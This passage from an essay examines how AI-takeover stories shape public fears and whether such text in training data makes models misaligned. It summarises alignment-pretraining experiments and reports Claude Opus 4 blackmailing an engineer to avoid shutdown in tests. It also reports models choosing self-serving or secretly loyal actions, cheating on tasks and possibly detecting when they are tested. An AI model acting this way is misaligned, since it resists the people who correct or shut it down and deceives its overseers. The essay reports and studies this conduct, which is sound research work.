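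It would be hard to show that the nickname changed any decision. Polls found no sharp change in broad opinion about AI after the breach. A government or company that tightened its rules after July had a real break-in to respond to, with or without *The Terminator*. One possible comparison is with the breaches that Anthropic disclosed later that month. If a memorable name keeps an incident in the news, the Hugging Face breach should have received longer-lasting coverage than those did. But it also became public first, which could explain any such difference.

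### The argument over Terminator pictures

Some of the people who most want the public to take AI risk seriously wish reporters would stop using the Terminator in stories about it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, has complained about this for years. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days every article about its AI work "had a Terminator in it".

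Javorsky objects that the picture misleads people about the danger by making them imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malice. A reader who knows that no such robot exists may dismiss the whole article. Some of the students in Budapest reacted to films in roughly this way, becoming more positive about AI because the films portrayed it so negatively. Javorsky said "every article" from memory, not from a count, but the Royal Society also found that many British newspapers used these pictures.

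The institute has also paid for other kinds of story. It runs a competition in which teams imagine good futures with AI, and it helped set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. But in 2017 it also released *Slaughterbots*, a frightening short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. It seems to object more to stories that misdescribe the danger than to stories that frighten people.

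The case for using a familiar story is that people can't take a danger seriously until they notice it. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise on films because they hope to frighten the public into supporting their cause. The advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects from space threatening the Earth, wanted to reduce what he calls the "giggle factor". Kirby thinks people took the danger more seriously afterwards, and mentions public hearings on it. Bankston makes a similar point about Ware, whose warnings the Pentagon ignored for years until a Hollywood film brought them to the president's attention.

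Both sides could be right, because a picture of the Terminator can attract readers and also make an article less convincing. Suppose that 1,000 people would read an article without the picture, and 30 per cent of them would take its warning seriously. With the picture, 2,000 people would read it, but only 10 per cent would take the warning seriously. The number of people persuaded would fall from 300 to 200. The picture would have to triple the readership to keep that number at 300.

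Nobody has published the figures needed to do this calculation for real articles. Young and Carpenter's work on killer robots offers only modest support to the picture's defenders, since it found limited evidence that mentioning *The Terminator* could change opinions by itself. *WarGames* is also a favorable example, because Ware had checked the part of the plot that worried Reagan. Cameron's film had no comparable adviser on how an AI might escape from a test, and it came out decades before anyone could have run such a test.

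A well-known film may help a campaigner introduce AI risk to an official who has never thought about it. But once officials are choosing between remedies, a picture of a metal skeleton with a gun is likely to lead them towards the wrong ones.

### From a mention to a cause

Officials have good reasons to mention films that never influenced them. A shared plot quickly explains an unfamiliar danger, and reporters enjoy the anecdote. Suppose, for illustration, that officials make 100 decisions after seeing a relevant film, and that the film influenced 10 of those decisions. If officials mention the film in 80 per cent of the cases it influenced and in 40 per cent of the others, they will mention it 8 times when it mattered and 36 times when it didn't. Only 8 of the 44 mentions, about 18 per cent, would then reflect a real influence. The same problem arises whenever people often mention films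 that didn't influence them.

Such stories also survive selectively, which adds to the difficulty. The Reagans showed films to their staff at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights throughout his presidency. People remember *WarGames* because a directive followed it, and hardly anybody writes about the films after which nothing happened.

Counting mentions of these stories could miss some of their influence as well as exaggerate it. A cautious official who saw how lawmakers reacted to Reagan's summary of the plot might keep quiet about a film that had changed their own mind. Someone who grew up with these stories may not know that they had an effect.

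Records made before the decision would be better evidence, especially if they showed officials adopting something that was in the story but not in the advice they already had. The *WarGames* case comes closest, because Reagan asked his question before the working group met, and the group then added computers to a policy about telecommunications. A note from August 1983 explaining why the group added them would be stronger evidence than another interview about the night at Camp David.

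## Takeover stories as training data for AI systems

Developers train AI systems on the same novels, film summaries and forecasts that people read, so takeover stories might affect how machines behave as well as what people fear. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, described this concern in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Self-fulfilling misalignment would occur if training on text about misaligned AI made systems misaligned.

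### How a model could learn the part

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a quarrel or a film script. Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant by showing it example conversations, teaching it which of two answers people prefer, and rewarding it for solving problems.

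A base model asked to play an AI may draw on how its training text portrays AIs. If most of those AIs resist being switched off, the model is likely to write one that resists too. Later training may not fully remove this tendency.

Models can apply facts about an AI to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which a model read that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent makes Pangolin. When researchers told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. During training, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's research, probably because its training text included published transcripts from that research.

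Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He has noticed that the misbehaviour that researchers find often closely matches what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, they may simply have been correct, or researchers may find mainly what they look for.

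### Models trained with and without AI text

In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues published *Alignment Pretraining*, the first controlled test of how text about AI in training data affects a language model's behavior. They trained models from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI, then compared them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

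The researchers trained the ordinary model on 550 billion tokens. For a filtered model, they removed text about AI, along with unfriendly descriptions of other intelligent non-humans. This took out about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the rest. They trained two more models on the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of extra text written by other AI systems. The extra text showed AIs making misaligned choices in risky situations for one model, and AIs behaving well for the other.

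The researchers then put each model in 4,174 situations and asked it to choose between two actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned action always served an instrumental goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

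The extra text covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, averaging about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions were held out to check whether the models had learned anything more general.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Main questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
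| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

("At the end" means in a final billion tokens of base training, half of them extra text.)

Good examples had a large effect, even in situations the extra text didn't cover. Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices on the main questions only from 45 to 51 per cent, both close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. They didn't raise it on the held-out questions, so the model may have learned only what AIs did in those particular situations. Bad examples at the end of training did much more harm, including on the held-out questions.

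The filtered model is the best evidence about the effect of text written by people, and it made noticeably fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. But the filter removed news, research and everyday discussion of AI along with the stories, so the comparison can't show that stories like *The Terminator* caused any of the difference.

### When bad examples help

After further training, the model that had been given extra text about misaligned AI throughout made misaligned choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. The lower rate suggests that bad examples do not simply teach bad behaviour.

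Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clearer idea of it. They cite earlier work in which toxic text early in training had a similar effect. On this view, a model never trained on stories of treacherous machines might be worse at recognising its own treachery. But the model trained on the bad examples last still did worse than the ordinary model after further training, so timing seems to matter as well as content.

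Either result could also be partly luck. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, which was too much computing for the researchers to repeat runs with different random starting points. They also couldn't explain why the first of these models became better behaved during the last tenth of its base training, while still being given bad examples.

The tests were also simple, asking the models to choose option A or B in a single question. That is very different from running a company's computers for a week, which these models were too weak to attempt. The further training left out some methods that leading companies now use, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests rather than AIs seeking power.

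The extra text in the main experiment mixed science fiction passages and film plots with imitation news articles, lectures and research papers, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of stories. In a separate test, the researchers used only fiction with good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the mixed documents. Much of their text was plot and scenery, and the AI characters seldom faced the kind of choice the test questions covered. Fiction with bad AI characters may therefore have little effect too, though the experiment did not test such fiction alone.

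### Do the effects last in larger models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests some of the same documents on a much more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. It compares three versions of the model. After pretraining, one was trained on about 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, without any safety training.

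On the questions Tice and colleagues had written, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the version trained without them, or better. The version trained on documents about misaligned AI did best on one test of concern for people's long-term welfare. The versions showed no clear overall difference on a set of tasks, some of which they could complete only by cheating.

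OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly, may help a model learn good behaviour later. It also raises the less reassuring possibility that the documents made the model better at detecting when it was being tested.

Larger models can pick up a motive from documents, but they can also lose it easily. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 110 billion parameters using an invented job, choosing crews for trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

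When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, to favour profit and repeated the training. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it could still recall the rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found a similar weakness in a smaller model. Training on documents about compassion for animals made the model's answers more compassionate than training on example conversations did, but the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

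If a little later training can erase what a model learned from documents, as these results suggest, it may erase Skynet's influence, which is reassuring. But it may also erase the influence of a million stories about kind machines, particularly if developers accidentally reward cheating.

### Anthropic blames the internet

Anthropic has made the strongest claims about fiction's influence on AI systems. In its tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96 per cent of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude's later training was mostly about conversation and gave it little guidance on acting alone with tools. In its account, the model treated an unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It "most likely learned" those expectations from science fiction.

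The researchers have some evidence for the first part. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it were no longer playing the character Anthropic had trained. Models also misbehaved less after the researchers trained them on new stories about admirable AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on such stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

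The improvement lasted through further training aimed at preventing harm. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but Anthropic changed many other things as well. In one experiment, training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on situations much like the test.

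None of this shows that bad stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Yet Anthropic said on social media that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) reported that claim and called it, on one reading, the simplest possible explanation.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an online critique, disputes that stories about misaligned AI led Claude to attempt blackmail in a test. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. In the comments below the critique, its writer suggests two other explanations. Claude may have imitated human blackmailers, since the test resembled a thriller, with a secret affair and a threat to Claude's position. Or later training may have given Claude a weak drive for power. Training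 on many positive stories could have overcome either tendency.

A commenter replied that the good stories are still useful evidence, because they show that what a model learned before its later training affects how it behaves afterwards. That is fair, but it supports a broader claim than Anthropic's. To test its narrower claim, Anthropic would need to train two otherwise identical models, one without stories about evil AI, and compare how often they blackmail people.

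Anthropic had already linked fiction about AI to the behavior of real systems. The critique quotes a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei says science fiction about rebellious AIs might lead a real one to rebel. It also quotes a February post in which three of his colleagues call many fictional AIs "bad role models". The critique describes this theory as suspiciously convenient for an AI company, because it seems to shift the blame to novelists and critics.

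It is also unclear why Anthropic's stories worked when the *Huckleberry Finn* rewrites had so little effect. Some of Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons and inner life, which may have taught its models more than descriptions of good deeds alone. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what makes such a story effective.

### Filter, add or keep quiet

The most obvious remedy is to filter stories about evil AI out of the training data. Developers could also keep the stories and label them as bad examples. According to Transformer, a filter has to catch about 90% of the harmful text to work, while a model trained on labelled stories may learn to recognise similar ones that nobody labelled.

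There is a stronger case for removing some texts than others. The critique would weakly support leaving out stories about Skynet but keeping essays about instrumental goals. A capable model could work out from history that power is useful, and it could find the missing essays once it went online. A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article similarly said that a real machine might have the same good reasons as a fictional one to resist being switched off. However, Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, wants to filter out descriptions of security measures so that an AI would have to invent its own ways around them and might make mistakes that people could catch.

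In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples did more than filtering, but it lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers can also add documents that explain the behaviour they want. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents of this kind. The results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues are good reasons not to rely on this alone.

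Useful examples may also need to include some of the danger. The good documents often described an AI that considered the misaligned action and then rejected it. A developer who removed the takeover plot entirely would have trouble writing such documents.

The remaining proposal is that people should write differently about AI takeover or stop publishing such scenarios. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answers readers who said this about *AI 2027*. It discusses an earlier experiment in which training a model on documents about AIs cheating on tasks made it cheat more. Every kind of later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating. The AI Futures Project thinks a prophecy fulfils itself only if it is very prominent in the training data and developers do little to correct it. The group has an obvious interest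 in this conclusion, but most of the later experiments support it.

The quantities also suggest that one writer's restraint would make little difference. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples through training, which raised misaligned choices by 6 points on one set of questions. At three-quarters of a word per token, those examples would fill about 41,000 novels of 100,000 words each. The smaller amount added at the end of training did far more harm, but even that would fill nearly 4,000 novels.

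The Claude 4 case is a reason not to rely too much on this arithmetic. Transcripts from a single research project seem to have affected that model, perhaps because they were about Claude itself.

Silence about AI takeover would do more harm than the other remedies. Warnings can make people more concerned about AI, at least for a short time, and people can't prepare for a danger that nobody will describe. If the theory of self-fulfilling misalignment is wrong, people would lose those warnings and gain nothing. If it is right, a few companies can remove the text from their training data much more easily than everyone can stop writing it, and those companies are responsible for what they build. Researchers who publish transcripts of a scheming AI could still help by labelling the files clearly, so that developers can leave them out.
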